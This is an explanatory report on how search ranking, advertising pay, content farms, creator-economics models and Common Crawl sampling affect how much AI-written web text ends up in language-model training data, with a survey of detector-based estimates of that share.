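# How Search and Recommendation Incentives Shape the Share of AI-Written Text in Future Training Data

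## How web pages are ranked, paid for and collected as training data

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of existing text, called its training corpus. Much of that text comes from the public web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of web pages open to automated collection contained machine-written text, meaning text that a model had generated or edited.

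Search engines, recommendation feeds and advertising programmes influence the share of AI-written text in future training data because they direct readers and money to some pages rather than others. A publisher who expects to earn from a page has a reason to write it, or to have a model write it. Once the page is on the open web, developers may collect it to train the next model. Several organisations run the stages between writing and training, each by its own rules. To show how these stages fit together, this section follows one example, a small household-advice site's article on how to descale an electric kettle.

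### From publication to a reader

Google's crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, may discover a page through a link from one it has already visited or through a sitemap, a list of addresses supplied by the site's owner. Google's software then analyses the text and groups the page with others that closely resemble it. It selects one page from each group to show in results and may add that page to the index, the database that Google searches. In *How Search works*, Google tells site owners that it guarantees none of these steps and takes no money for better placement.

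In *United States v. Google* (2024), the antitrust case over Google's search business, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described how Google narrows the web to a page of results. Trillions of pages exist, and Google's index holds hundreds of billions of them. For each query, Google retrieves tens of thousands of pages from the index, then scores them more closely to select several hundred. About ten reach the first page of results.

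The ranking system, the software that orders the results, combines many signals. One is a page's wording, which language-processing software compares with the query even when the two share few words. Another is the pattern of links between pages. Google still lists PageRank, its original measure of importance, among its core systems. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives a form of PageRank in which each page's score is divided equally among its outgoing links, and a page's score is the sum of the shares it receives. A page with a score of 10 and five outgoing links passes 2 to each page it links to. The kettle article has hardly any links pointing to it, so its score is close to zero.

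Clicks also affect ranking. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that a Google signal named Navboost records which results people clicked after which queries, and that Google trains it on thirteen months of these records. A new article has no click history. Google built some of its later systems to fill that gap by generalising from the language of the page, so they presumably count for more when the page is new. Links and clicks do not directly measure whether a person wrote the text.

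A recommendation feed works without a query. Software at Facebook or TikTok gathers a pool of candidate items, and a model that has learned from past behaviour estimates how likely a given user is to click on each item, linger on it or share it. A common design multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(long read) + w₃ × P(share) + …

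The feed shows the highest-scoring items first. An article on kettles answers a question that few people have at any given moment, so it will probably do badly in the feed unless the headline makes people curious. Search can bring it a few readers at a time for years, whereas feeds tend to send many readers for a day or two and then none.

### From a visit to income

Display advertising is the easiest way to earn money from those readers. The owner pastes a piece of code into the page, and an advertising network such as Google's AdSense adds advertisements when the page loads. Under Google's *AdSense revenue share*, the owner keeps 80 percent of what remains after the advertiser's buying platform takes its fee, or about 68 cents of each dollar spent through Google Ads. AdSense used to pay mainly for clicks, but in *Evolving how publishers monetize with AdSense*, Google announced that it would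 pay per impression, meaning each time an advertisement is displayed. The owner can therefore earn a fraction of a cent even from a visitor who learns nothing and leaves after ten seconds.

A site owner who links to a shop's descaling powder through an affiliate link earns a commission only if a reader buys it. Google's search rules allow such links but forbid bulk pages that mainly serve to manipulate rankings, no matter how the publisher made them. Platforms that host the material themselves, such as YouTube and X, pay creators directly, using formulas that count views or engagement.

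Whatever the source of income, the same condition decides whether the article was worth publishing:

profit = visits × revenue per visit − cost of the page

A web page makes a profit once the revenue from its visits exceeds the cost of producing it. Ranking systems affect how many visits the page gets, advertising and creator-payment rules affect how much revenue each visit brings in, and language models affect the production cost.

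In the first half of 2010, Demand Media, then the best-known publisher of cheap how-to articles, took in $11.81 per thousand page views (Vator, *Demand Media files for IPO*, 2010). It reportedly paid its freelance writers between $5 and $15 an article (Fortune, *Lack of demand for Demand Media*, 2010). At that rate of revenue, a $15 article needed about 1,270 page views to cover the writer's fee, and a $5 article about 420. A language model can draft the same article for a few cents or less, and a single page view at Demand Media's rate would cover a one-cent draft. A small site today may earn much less per view, but even at $2 per thousand views, five views would cover that draft. Hosting and editing cost extra in both cases.

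The change matters most to a publisher who cannot tell in advance which pages will rank. Suppose a successful article draws 5,000 views, worth about $59 at Demand Media's rate, and the others draw none. To break even, the publisher needs about one article in four to succeed if each costs $15, but only one in 5,900 if each costs one cent. At the lower cost, it makes sense to publish thousands of pages to find the few that will attract readers. This calculation takes the number of readers as given, and each publisher would earn less once many others did the same.

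### Content farms before language models

Publishers followed this arithmetic well before 2022, using human writers. A content farm is a site or group of sites that publishes cheap pages in bulk to earn money from search or feed traffic. Demand Media began operations in 2006 by buying eHow, a how-to site, and eNom, a registrar of internet domain names. It chose topics by analysing search queries. According to Poynter, the company cut the cost of its articles to what advertisers would pay, rather than looking for advertisers to cover a given cost. In its filing to go public, quoted in CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*, Demand Media reported having more than 10,000 freelancers and producing over 5,700 articles and videos a day. Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO* reports from the same filing that about 40 percent of page views on the company's own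 sites came directly from search engines, mostly Google.

Individual articles seem to have been good investments. Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010), a blog post on the filing, gives an internal rate of return of 58 percent for the articles that eHow published in the third quarter of 2008, counting income up to June 2010. Demand Media still made a net loss of $22 million in 2009. It also spread the cost of its articles over five years, arguing that most would keep drawing readers. Fortune described this practice as unique among online media companies.

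On 24 February 2011 Google announced a change to its ranking system, later nicknamed Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8 percent of queries in the United States. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) described the targets as sites that add little value for users, copy from other sites or are not very useful. To check the change, Google compared its results with data from a browser extension that let users block sites. The change caught 84 percent of the several dozen most-blocked domains.

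The update did not lower eHow's rankings at first, though rivals such as Mahalo fell, according to Sistrix data cited in Weintraub's *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (2011). In April Google extended the change to all English-language users and began to use data on blocked sites in ranking, which affected about another 2 percent of US queries (Google, 2011). Sistrix, a search-analytics firm, then reported that eHow's placement in search results had fallen by 66 percent. Demand Media called that figure "significantly overstated", according to Poynter's *Demand Media shares drop as it defends eHow decline*. The company reported a 20 percent fall in visits from search, according to Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media, its writers not so much* (2011). The two figures need not conflict, since Sistrix measured positions in the results and Demand Media counted visits.

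Demand Media declined gradually, though later accounts often wrongly describe a sudden collapse. Its revenue rose 28 percent in 2011 and page views across its network rose 26 percent, according to *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views* (2012). Benton's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* reports that eHow's US visitors fell by about a third, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, and attributes the fall to Google's changes. That is plausible, but one company's history is not enough to separate the effect of Google's changes from the effects of competitors or changing habits.

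The case does show how much the effect of a ranking penalty depends on the cost of writing. An article that would have drawn 2,000 views would have earned about $24 at Demand Media's rate. A 66 percent cut would leave about $8, which is too little to pay a writer $15 but hundreds of times the cost of a one-cent article. Panda also lowered pages in the results without removing them from the web, so other crawlers could still find them.

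### From the open web to a training corpus

One of those crawlers belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives part of the web about once a month and shares the results for free. Its November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages. Many developers start from this archive. Common Crawl, citing a 2024 report by the Mozilla Foundation, says that 64 percent of 47 language models used a filtered version of the archive, and that the archive supplied over 80 percent of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Large developers also run their own crawlers and license text from publishers, but they seldom disclose how much text comes from each source.

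Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its archive as a sample that generally takes a random subset of each site's pages. Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, asked on Common Crawl's mailing list how the crawler selects sites. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, answered that addresses come from links and sitemaps, and that a domain's harmonic centrality sets how many of its pages the crawler samples. Harmonic centrality measures how close a domain is to all the others in the network of links. It is the sum of 1/d over all other domains, where d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two domains, so a domain one link away adds 1 and a domain four links away adds a quarter. Nagel (2022) also mentioned a random factor in an earlier answer, in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*.

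This rule doesn't use Google's rankings or click records. The kettle article can enter the archive even if nobody has ever read it, as long as another page links to it or a sitemap lists it. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in the archive, because its crawler avoids overloading servers and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner states which crawlers may fetch what.

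The age of the pages complicates any count because a monthly crawl mixes newly published pages with older ones that are still online. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 479 million of the crawl's 2.10 billion pages, or 23 percent, had addresses the crawler had never visited before, but some of those pages may have been online for years. The crawler also returns less and less often to pages that do not change (Common Crawl, 2026), so an old article may be in an earlier crawl but missing from the latest one.

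Little of what Common Crawl stores is prose. In the June release, the raw pages take up 82.68 tebibytes compressed and the plain text takes up 5.69, about 7 percent as much. Developers who build a corpus first extract the main text and discard menus, advertisements and code. They then remove duplicates, often by breaking each document into short overlapping runs of words and dropping documents that share most of their runs with another. Ten articles about kettles may all remain after this step if a model has worded each one differently. Finally, a quality filter, either a set of rules or a program that scores each page, selects the pages to keep.

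Training has two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model reads the corpus one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and attitudes. The kettle article contributes perhaps a thousand of those tokens, so any effect of machine-written text has to come from patterns that recur across very many pages. Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and reward it for responses that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. In both phases, they may also use deliberate synthetic data, which is text they have generated for training. They choose and check that text, whereas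 machine-written pages from the web usually arrive unlabelled.

### Written, seen, collected, learned

Since each stage has its own rules, evidence about one stage cannot stand in for evidence about another. Four questions need separate answers:

- What gets written? This depends on what publishers pay for a page and expect to earn from it.
- What gets seen? Search engines and feeds settle this, and a count of the pages that exist says little about it.
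- What gets collected? The answer lies with crawlers, with site owners who block them, and with the filters that developers apply afterwards.
- What gets learned? Only experiments on trained models can establish this, because a text may sit in a corpus and leave little trace, or post-training may override what it taught.

A page can rank well in search and still be left out of training data, or rank poorly and be collected anyway. A newspaper with millions of readers may add nothing to Common Crawl's archive because it blocks the crawler. Google lets site owners use robots.txt to withhold their pages from the training of future Gemini models without affecting their place in Search. A content farm that Google has pushed down to the fiftieth page of results loses its income, but any crawler its owner has not blocked can still collect its articles.

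Search can still affect collection, but more slowly. The owner of a site without visitors has little reason to write more and may stop paying for the domain, which can take the site offline. Sites that people find through search also tend to attract links, which raise their harmonic centrality and therefore the number of their pages that Common Crawl samples. Both effects follow from the rules described above, but their strength would have to be measured.

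## Economic models of when creators switch to AI

The break-even calculations in the previous section left out competition between publishers. Economists use equilibrium models to study how competition affects the choice between writing an article and generating it. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. The papers below derive their results from assumptions and simulations, and none fits its model to data from the web. The models can show whether an incentive raises or lowers the share of text written by humans, and what that depends on, but they cannot estimate the actual share.

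### Why some people keep creating

Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, adapts an old argument about financial markets. If prices already reflected everything worth knowing, nobody would pay to find anything out, and then prices could not reflect it. In Li's version everyone wants content and can get it in two ways. Creating it costs C and brings a benefit R, which is larger than C. Using an AI costs a smaller amount c and brings a benefit r(λ), where λ is the share of people who create. The AI learns from what those people make, so r(λ) rises with λ. With no creators the AI is worthless, and with everyone creating it is almost as good as human work. People move to the better option until the two are level:

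R − C = r(λ) − c

Full replacement cannot last under these assumptions. If nobody created, AI users would incur cost c without any benefit, and anyone who returned to creating would gain R − C. A world without AI use cannot last either, because the AI would then offer nearly the same benefit as creating at a lower cost.

Li also states that the human share λ falls as the cost of AI rises, but the equation implies the opposite. It can be rearranged as r(λ) = R − C + c, so a higher c requires a higher r(λ), and r(λ) rises only if λ does. Suppose R = 10, C = 4 and r(λ) = 10λ. The human share is then 70 percent at c = 1 and 80 percent at c = 2. Cheaper AI therefore means fewer human creators, as one would expect. The slip doesn't affect the main result, but that result puts little constraint on the size of the human share. With free AI, the share in this example is 60 percent, but it drops to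 10 percent if creating costs 9 instead of 4.

The weak point is the assumption that AI is worthless without current creators, because old text remains available when people stop writing. If an AI trained on that text gives a benefit r(0) large enough that r(0) − c is at least R − C, full replacement is an equilibrium after all. Old pages may well be enough for advice on descaling a kettle, which has hardly changed in decades, but they cannot cover yesterday's council meeting. The argument against full replacement is therefore much stronger for writing about new things than for writing in general. Li also acknowledges that the conclusion may change once AI can learn directly from the physical world.

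### Crowded and neglected niches

Li's creators make content for their own use, so the model has no audience to compete for. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, adds one. Readers differ in what they want from a topic, and three distributions describe the platform:

- p is the audience density, the share of readers who want each variety. Creators follow the same distribution, each able to write the variety they like themselves.
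- g is the AI's output density, the share of its output that falls on each variety.
- q is the content density, the share of published items of each variety.

Engagement with a variety grows with both readers and items, but with diminishing returns, in proportion to p^α × q^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by the number of items and subtracting the platform's commission γ gives what each creator earns:

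revenue per item = (1 − γ) × (p/q)^α

An item earns more where there are more readers per item. Each creator publishes at most one item. Writing it by hand costs c and produces the creator's own variety. Generating it with AI costs nothing, but its variety is drawn at random from g, the distribution of the AI's output, so a creator who uses AI expects to earn the average revenue across that distribution.

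Chaimanowong's "AI-slop" lemma shows that once AI is available, no equilibrium has the mix of content that readers want, unless the AI's own mix matches it perfectly. If the platform had the mix readers want (q = p), every item would earn the same amount, 1 − γ, whatever its variety. Creators would then have no reason to bear the cost of writing, so all of them would use AI and the mix would become g instead of p.

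In a hypothetical example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, half the readers of kettle articles want a general guide (niche A), and half want advice from someone who has tried several methods on one old model (niche B), so p = (0.5, 0.5). The AI produces the general guide 80% of the time, so g = (0.8, 0.2). We set α = 0.5 and γ = 0. If everyone uses AI, an item in A earns √(0.5/0.8) = 0.79 and one in B earns √(0.5/0.2) = 1.58. An AI user can therefore expect to earn 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 1.58 = 0.95. Writing by hand for niche B earns 1.58 − c, which is better only if c is below 0.63.

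When c is lower than that, people write for B until its revenue falls enough that the two methods pay the same, which happens when an item in B earns 1.25c more than an item in A. If h is the human share, niche A holds 0.8(1 − h) of all items and niche B holds 0.2 + 0.8h.

| Writing cost c | Human share of items | Revenue per item in A | Revenue per item in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0.79 | 1.58 |
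| 0.4 | about 10% | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | about 22% | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| close to 0 | close to 37.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All the human work is in niche B. In niche A, a human-written item earns less than the AI's average even before subtracting the cost of writing it. The last row matters most for training data because AI still writes 62.5 percent of the items even when the balance of topics is perfect for readers. A platform that cares only about engagement has no reason to raise the human share further, because readers in this model care about variety and not about who wrote the items.

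Human writing declines quickly as the AI covers niche B better. If the AI put 30 percent of its output in niche B instead of 20, the highest writing cost at which anyone still writes would drop from 0.63 to 0.31, so the 10 percent who wrote at c = 0.4 would all switch to AI.

### Changing what creators are paid

Chaimanowong proposes that the platform pay a fixed bonus for every item whose ordinary revenue reaches a threshold, which requires no AI detector. High revenue indicates that readers want a variety that AI under-supplies, so the bonus mostly draws human creators into neglected niches. AI items that happen to fall in those niches also receive the bonus.

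In the illustration with c = 0.4, suppose the platform pays a bonus of 0.25 to any item that earns at least 1.1. Only items in B qualify. A human writer always collects the bonus and an AI user collects it one time in five, so the bonus has the same effect as cutting the writing cost by 0.2, and the human share rises from about 10 to about 22 percent. However, the bonuses equal almost 10 percent of all revenue on the platform, while the larger human share raises engagement by only about 2 percent. If the writing cost and bonus are scaled to creators' pay, the platform would recover the expense only with a commission above roughly 84 percent.

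Chaimanowong finds cases in which the bonus raises profit, but the numerical examples use commissions of 85 and 90 percent, while the paper gives 30 to 45 percent as typical of large platforms. Even at 85 percent, one example with a high writing cost shows that the platform does best to pay nothing and leave all the writing to AI if the AI devotes a fifth of its output to the neglected half of the audience. The scheme is more convincing as a way to buy human writing than as something a platform would adopt out of self-interest.

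A platform's self-interest could change if its content also trained the next AI. Chaimanowong simulated this over ten periods with a small generator of the type used for images, retraining it each time on what creators had published in the previous period. Readers' tastes clustered around two points on a line. Without a bonus, the content drifted to the middle, where there were few readers, and profit in the last period was 0.705. With the best of the tested bonuses, the content stayed clustered around both points and profit was 0.801. The simulation again used a 90 percent commission, and a distribution on a line is a very simple stand-in for text.

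No bonus of this kind can remove AI altogether, because an AI item and a human item of the same variety earn the same reward. A rule that withholds pay from AI items can, provided that the platform can tell them apart well enough. Suppose it strips pay from a share d of AI items and wrongly from a share f of human items. On an all-human platform in the illustration, every item earns 1. A person who writes expects 1 − f − c. Someone who switches to AI expects 1 − d. Nobody gains by switching if

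d − f ≥ c

Here c is the writing cost as a fraction of what an item earns. In the earlier Demand Media example, with a $15 fee and about $24 in revenue, c would be about 0.64. A detector that caught 80 percent of AI items and wrongly flagged 20 percent of human ones would fall just short, because the difference between the two rates, 0.6, is less than c. Cutting false flags to 5 percent would be enough, and would help as much as catching another 15 percent of AI items. A weaker rule still helps. In the two-niche example with c = 0.4, catching only 30 percent of AI items and wrongly flagging 5 percent of human ones would raise the human share from about 10 to about 25 percent.

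Some platforms have adopted such rules. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists Medium, Pixiv and Reddit as barring payment for any AI-generated content. Of all the platforms it covers, only Medium and SoundCloud mention how they detect violations. Content that loses its pay stays online, where crawlers can still collect it, so in these models the rule reduces AI-written text only by discouraging people from making it.

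### Creators with different costs

Chaimanowong's creators all face the same writing cost. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets costs differ between creators. In its contest model, each creator's share of readers equals their share of all the content on a topic, weighted by quality. The AI gets stronger as it has more human content to learn from. Creators can use the AI for free or make their own content, at a cost that rises ever faster as they produce more.

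For a single topic, Yao and colleagues prove that under certain conditions an equilibrium exists in which the creators with the highest costs use AI and the most efficient ones keep working by hand. The share using AI rises as AI improves and as more creators enter the market, and it falls as the audience grows. If the number of creators rises much faster than traffic, all but a few of the most efficient creators end up using AI. In simulations, those who still worked by hand each produced more than before because they had fewer human rivals, even as total human output fell. When Yao and colleagues instead treated AI as a fixed outside competitor and let people choose among five topics, people moved from popular topics to niche ones once AI was strong enough. The two-niche example shows the same retreat under a different setup.

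Human and AI creation can coexist without settling into stable shares. Yao and colleagues construct a case with more than one topic in which no equilibrium exists. One creator switches to AI, and the other responds to the stiffer competition by producing less. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first creator goes back to working without it. That makes AI attractive to the second creator, and the cycle starts again. On such a platform, the human share would keep changing even if technology and demand stayed the same.

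These results depend on Yao and colleagues' assumption that the AI learns only from human content, which they make because too much synthetic data harms a model. Under this assumption, a decline in human work weakens the AI at once and draws people back. This correction would happen much later, or not at all, if a developer could not separate human text from AI text or could rely on a large stock of old human text.

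### Sharing revenue for training data

Another way to support human work is to pay people for what the AI learns from them. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, study a platform that runs its own AI and returns a fraction ρ of the AI's revenue to creators who let it use their content. Sharing strengthens a competitor, so a creator weighs the payment against lost readers. For a given amount of content, creator i shares everything if ρ exceeds

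i's content ÷ (all human content + the AI's output trained on the others)

and shares nothing if ρ is lower. Big creators have the most to lose and hold out longest. With 20 equal creators and nobody else sharing, the threshold is 5 percent. Once one person shares, the AI improves, and since each holdout now has a smaller share of the market, the threshold for the others drops. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare the resulting cascade to a prisoner's dilemma. They also prove, for a standard family of cost functions, that a platform with enough creators can get everyone to share for any fixed positive fraction of its AI revenue, however small.

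Paying creators a larger fraction of the platform's AI revenue encourages more human work. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove this for creators with identical costs and find the same in simulations with unequal costs. But their equations also imply that a larger fraction doesn't change the human share of content when every creator shares, because the AI's output is then a constant multiple of human output and both grow in proportion. If that multiple is 0.5, people supply two-thirds of the platform's content, weighted by quality, whether the platform pays out 10 percent of its AI revenue or all of it.

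Payment can even reduce how much human work people buy. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace, such as a stock-photo site, with one higher-quality and one lower-quality creator. Customers can buy an existing work or prompt the site's AI, which has trained on both creators' work and can match a customer's taste exactly. The site sets one price for human work and another for AI output.

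If the site pays nothing for training data, the lower-quality creator stays only as long as sales cover the cost of taking part. When a creator leaves, the site loses their data and its AI gets worse, so the site keeps human work cheap enough to sell. If the site has to share AI revenue with creators, that income alone keeps the lower-quality creator on the site. The site then no longer needs to protect creators' sales, so it raises the price of human work and steers customers to the AI.

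Luo and colleagues illustrate their model with qualities of 0.7 and 0.4 and a 30 percent revenue share. At these values, their formulas give the AI about 60 percent of purchases without revenue sharing and 92.5 percent with it. Sharing also raises the price of human work from 0.35 to 0.63, while the AI's price and quality stay the same. The lower-quality creator loses every sale. Both creators still earn more than they would without sharing, because their share of AI revenue more than makes up for the lost sales, but customers are worse off.

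"Displacement" here means lost sales. Both creators' work stays available for training with or without payment, so human material does not drop out of the training data in this model, even though customers see less of it. It is less clear whether this would last, because Luo and colleagues take the quality of each creator's work as given and leave open whether data income would keep people producing new work. The mechanism also requires that creators can withdraw their data. A site with permanent rights to old work would have less reason to protect creators' sales, even if it did not pay for the data. If the AI takes a lot of effort to prompt well, customers return to human work. The result applies to marketplaces that set prices and run their own AI. A free, ad-funded site whose pages any crawler can copy lacks that bargaining power.

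### How far the results survive more realistic assumptions

The assumption that AI is free is a minor limitation. In the two-niche example, if each AI item costs k, creators compare c − k with the difference in revenue, so c = 0.4 and k = 0.2 give the same 22 percent human share as c = 0.2 with free AI. The cost k is tiny for bulk articles but becomes important when an editor has to check every claim.

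The assumption that readers can't tell AI text from human text is more doubtful. If they can, and they engage with AI text less, their reaction works like a detector. An all-human platform is then stable, even without a rule, if a creator who switched to AI would lose at least a fraction c of expected revenue. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model viewers who value content less if it is labelled as AI, and less still if the platform catches the creator hiding AI use. Such distrust gives creators a reason to conceal AI use as well as to avoid it. Wu and colleagues cite 2023 research that often found detectors to be less than 80 percent accurate.

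They also let the platform choose how strictly to enforce its rule. As AI gets better and cheaper, the most profitable policy moves from strict deterrence to partial screening and finally to no regulation. The condition d − f ≥ c treats d as fixed, but a platform that earns money from good AI content may not want a high d, even if its detector is excellent.

Mixed authorship is the biggest threat to the human-written niche in the two-niche example. Chaimanowong leaves out people who use AI as an assistant, arguing that they form a separate group and that tailoring the output takes effort. If a creator can steer an AI draft into niche B at a cost of 0.2, while writing by hand costs 0.4, nobody writes by hand, because the two articles earn the same. The 22 percent of items that people would have written at c = 0.2 still appear, but as edited machine text, and the wholly human share is zero.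 Human writing survives only if readers value something that steering cannot supply, such as the writer having tested the kettle, or if steering costs as much as writing.

Concern for reputation makes creators less likely to switch to AI. In Chaimanowong's model, creators take part once and disappear, so getting caught costs them one payment. Suppose instead that creators publish one item per period, that each period's income counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, and that anyone caught also loses all later income. With c = 0.4 and no false flags, catching just over 6 percent of AI items is enough to deter a switch, compared with 40 percent when creators take part once. If the platform also wrongly expels 5 percent of human writers each period, the required detection rate rises to about 14 percent. The threat of losing future income protects places where an account or a byline takes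 years to build, but it does little against a content farm that can register a new domain for a few dollars and start again.

Chaimanowong's model also assumes that every creator publishes at most one item, which probably makes the human share look too high, since a bulk publisher with AI can publish thousands. If creators split as in the example at c = 0.2, but each AI user posted ten items, people would write less than 3 percent of the total. The split would also change, because the extra items would lower everyone's revenue and fill part of niche B.

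## Measurements of how much of the web is machine-written

Economic models cannot show how much of the web is actually machine-written, so researchers have to sample pages and judge what wrote them. Estimates published in 2026 range from 7 to 50 percent, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some measured the machine-written share of all pages now online (the stock), while others measured the share of newly published pages (the flow). The flow is higher because the stock still includes pages that people wrote before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Researchers also used different units (pages, articles or whole sites) and different rules for how much of a text a model had to write before it counted as machine-written.

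All the estimates depend on detectors, which are programs that use a text's wording to classify it as human-written or machine-written. A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written texts it does not flag.

### Pages already online

Visokay and colleagues based their estimate of about 24 percent for August 2026 on 5.1 million pages from 506,000 domains, drawn from 71 Common Crawl snapshots going back to January 2019. They scored every page with Open Pangram, a free detector that Pangram Labs trained on labelled examples, and also scored pages containing English with a second detector, Binoculars. A statistical model then corrected for both detectors' errors and gave a 95 percent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent. The machine-written share hardly grew before February 2023. It then rose by 4.6 percentage points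 a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026) found less than half as much. It sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and also used Open Pangram. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among that snapshot's pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35 percent. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a date in their code, and these are probably more often blog posts and news items than shop or contact pages, so 35 percent may be too high for recent pages in general.

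### New pages and articles

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, measured the share of new web pages that contain AI-written text, using the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that stores dated copies of web pages. They sampled English pages month by month from August 2022 to May 2025, took the oldest stored copy of each, and ran the commercial detector Pangram v3 on its longest paragraph, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35 percent of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The date of the first stored copy only approximates the date of publication, since a page can be online for years before the archive copies it.

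The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the search-marketing firm Graphite. The firm selected 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl, counted an article as AI-generated if most of its text was, and averaged the results of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. The AI share reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025. It has stayed roughly level since, at 50.9 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

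An earlier Graphite study also found the plateau. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, the study covered 65,000 URLs and used a single detector, Surfer, which wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human articles. The newer estimates are on average 3.3 percentage points lower than that study's.

Graphite's figure is higher than Dolezal and colleagues' even though Graphite has a stricter rule for counting a text as machine-written. One likely reason is that Graphite included only articles and lists, which publishers often write to attract visitors and a model can easily produce. Another is that Dolezal and colleagues sampled one address per host, according to Visokay and colleagues, so a site with 10,000 generated articles counted no more than a site with one. In Graphite's sample, a site counts in proportion to how much it publishes.

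### Whole sites

False flags matter most when machine-written text is rare. Suppose 5 percent of sites are machine-written and a detector catches all of them, but also flags 1 percent of the human sites. About one in six of the flagged sites would then be human. In *DeGenTWeb* (2026), He and Govindan reduce this error by combining evidence from 15 pages on each site. Their system works in four steps:

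1. It extracts the main text of each page and keeps English pages with at least 200 tokens.
2. It removes pages that fail a quality filter designed for training corpora, and pages that mostly repeat text found elsewhere on the site.
3. Binoculars scores each remaining page.
4. A classifier looks at how the 15 scores are spread, using nine percentiles, and decides whether the site is dominated by machine text.

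He and Govindan trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 sites archived in 2014 and 1,172 copies of such sites in which language models had replaced the main text. It wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of the human sites and missed 1.5 percent of the machine-written ones. With one page per site instead of 15, it missed 15 percent. It also flagged almost none of the sites where a model had only polished human text, so its results cover a narrower category than most of the page counts.

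Of 117,069 sites in Common Crawl archives from 2020 to July 2026, the system classified 7.3 percent as machine-dominated. The often-quoted figure of 20.9 percent covers only the 2,839 sites archived between January and July 2026. He and Govindan dated each site by the earliest of its sampled pages, so this figure is closer to the share among new sites than the share among all sites online.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Detector | Share |
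|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Stock, August 2026: pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Stock, July 2026: all English pages | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Flow, mid-2025: English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words | Pangram v3, uncorrected | 35% |
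| Graphite | Flow, early 2026: English articles, if mostly AI-written | Average of three detectors | 50% |
| He and Govindan | New sites, January to July 2026, if dominated by machine text | Binoculars, 15 pages per site | 20.9% |
| He and Govindan | All sampled sites, 2020 to July 2026, by the same rule | Binoculars, 15 pages per site | 7.3% |

### Where machine-written pages are most common

Machine-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank and divided them into six tiers. In the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6 percent of pages contained machine-written text in August 2026. The share rose with each lower tier, reaching 27.5 percent in the last. The two lowest tiers include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and an Elks Lodge in Florida.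 They hold 99 percent of domains and about 70 percent of pages, and account for 79 percent of the growth since December 2021.

This gradient remained when Visokay and colleagues gave every tier the same mix of languages, domain types and page lengths. The machine-written share was then 11.1 percent in the top tier and 26.7 percent in the lowest. Detector errors would tend to hide the gradient, because Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9 percent of English pages from before 2022 as machine-written in the top tier and 2.7 percent in the lowest.

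The pattern fits the argument that a reputation discourages people from switching to AI, since an established institution has more to lose than an unknown site, but it doesn't prove it. A roofing contractor, who earns money from roofs rather than page views, may have a model write a page about gutters because he lacks the time to write it himself. Central institutions may also have older pages, which would lower their share of AI-written text even if they used AI just as much for new pages.

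The gradient affects training data because Common Crawl samples central domains more heavily. It ranks domains by harmonic centrality, which probably favours many of the same sites as PageRank, so the archive may contain less machine-written text than a crawl that sampled every domain at the same rate.

The machine-written share is highest for commercial (.com) addresses, at 29.5 percent, followed by 20.4 percent for .net, 14.6 percent for .org, 6.1 percent for .edu and 5.8 percent for .gov. Bestvater and colleagues found the same ranking at lower levels, with about 9 percent for .com, 4.6 percent for .org and 1 percent for both .edu and .gov.

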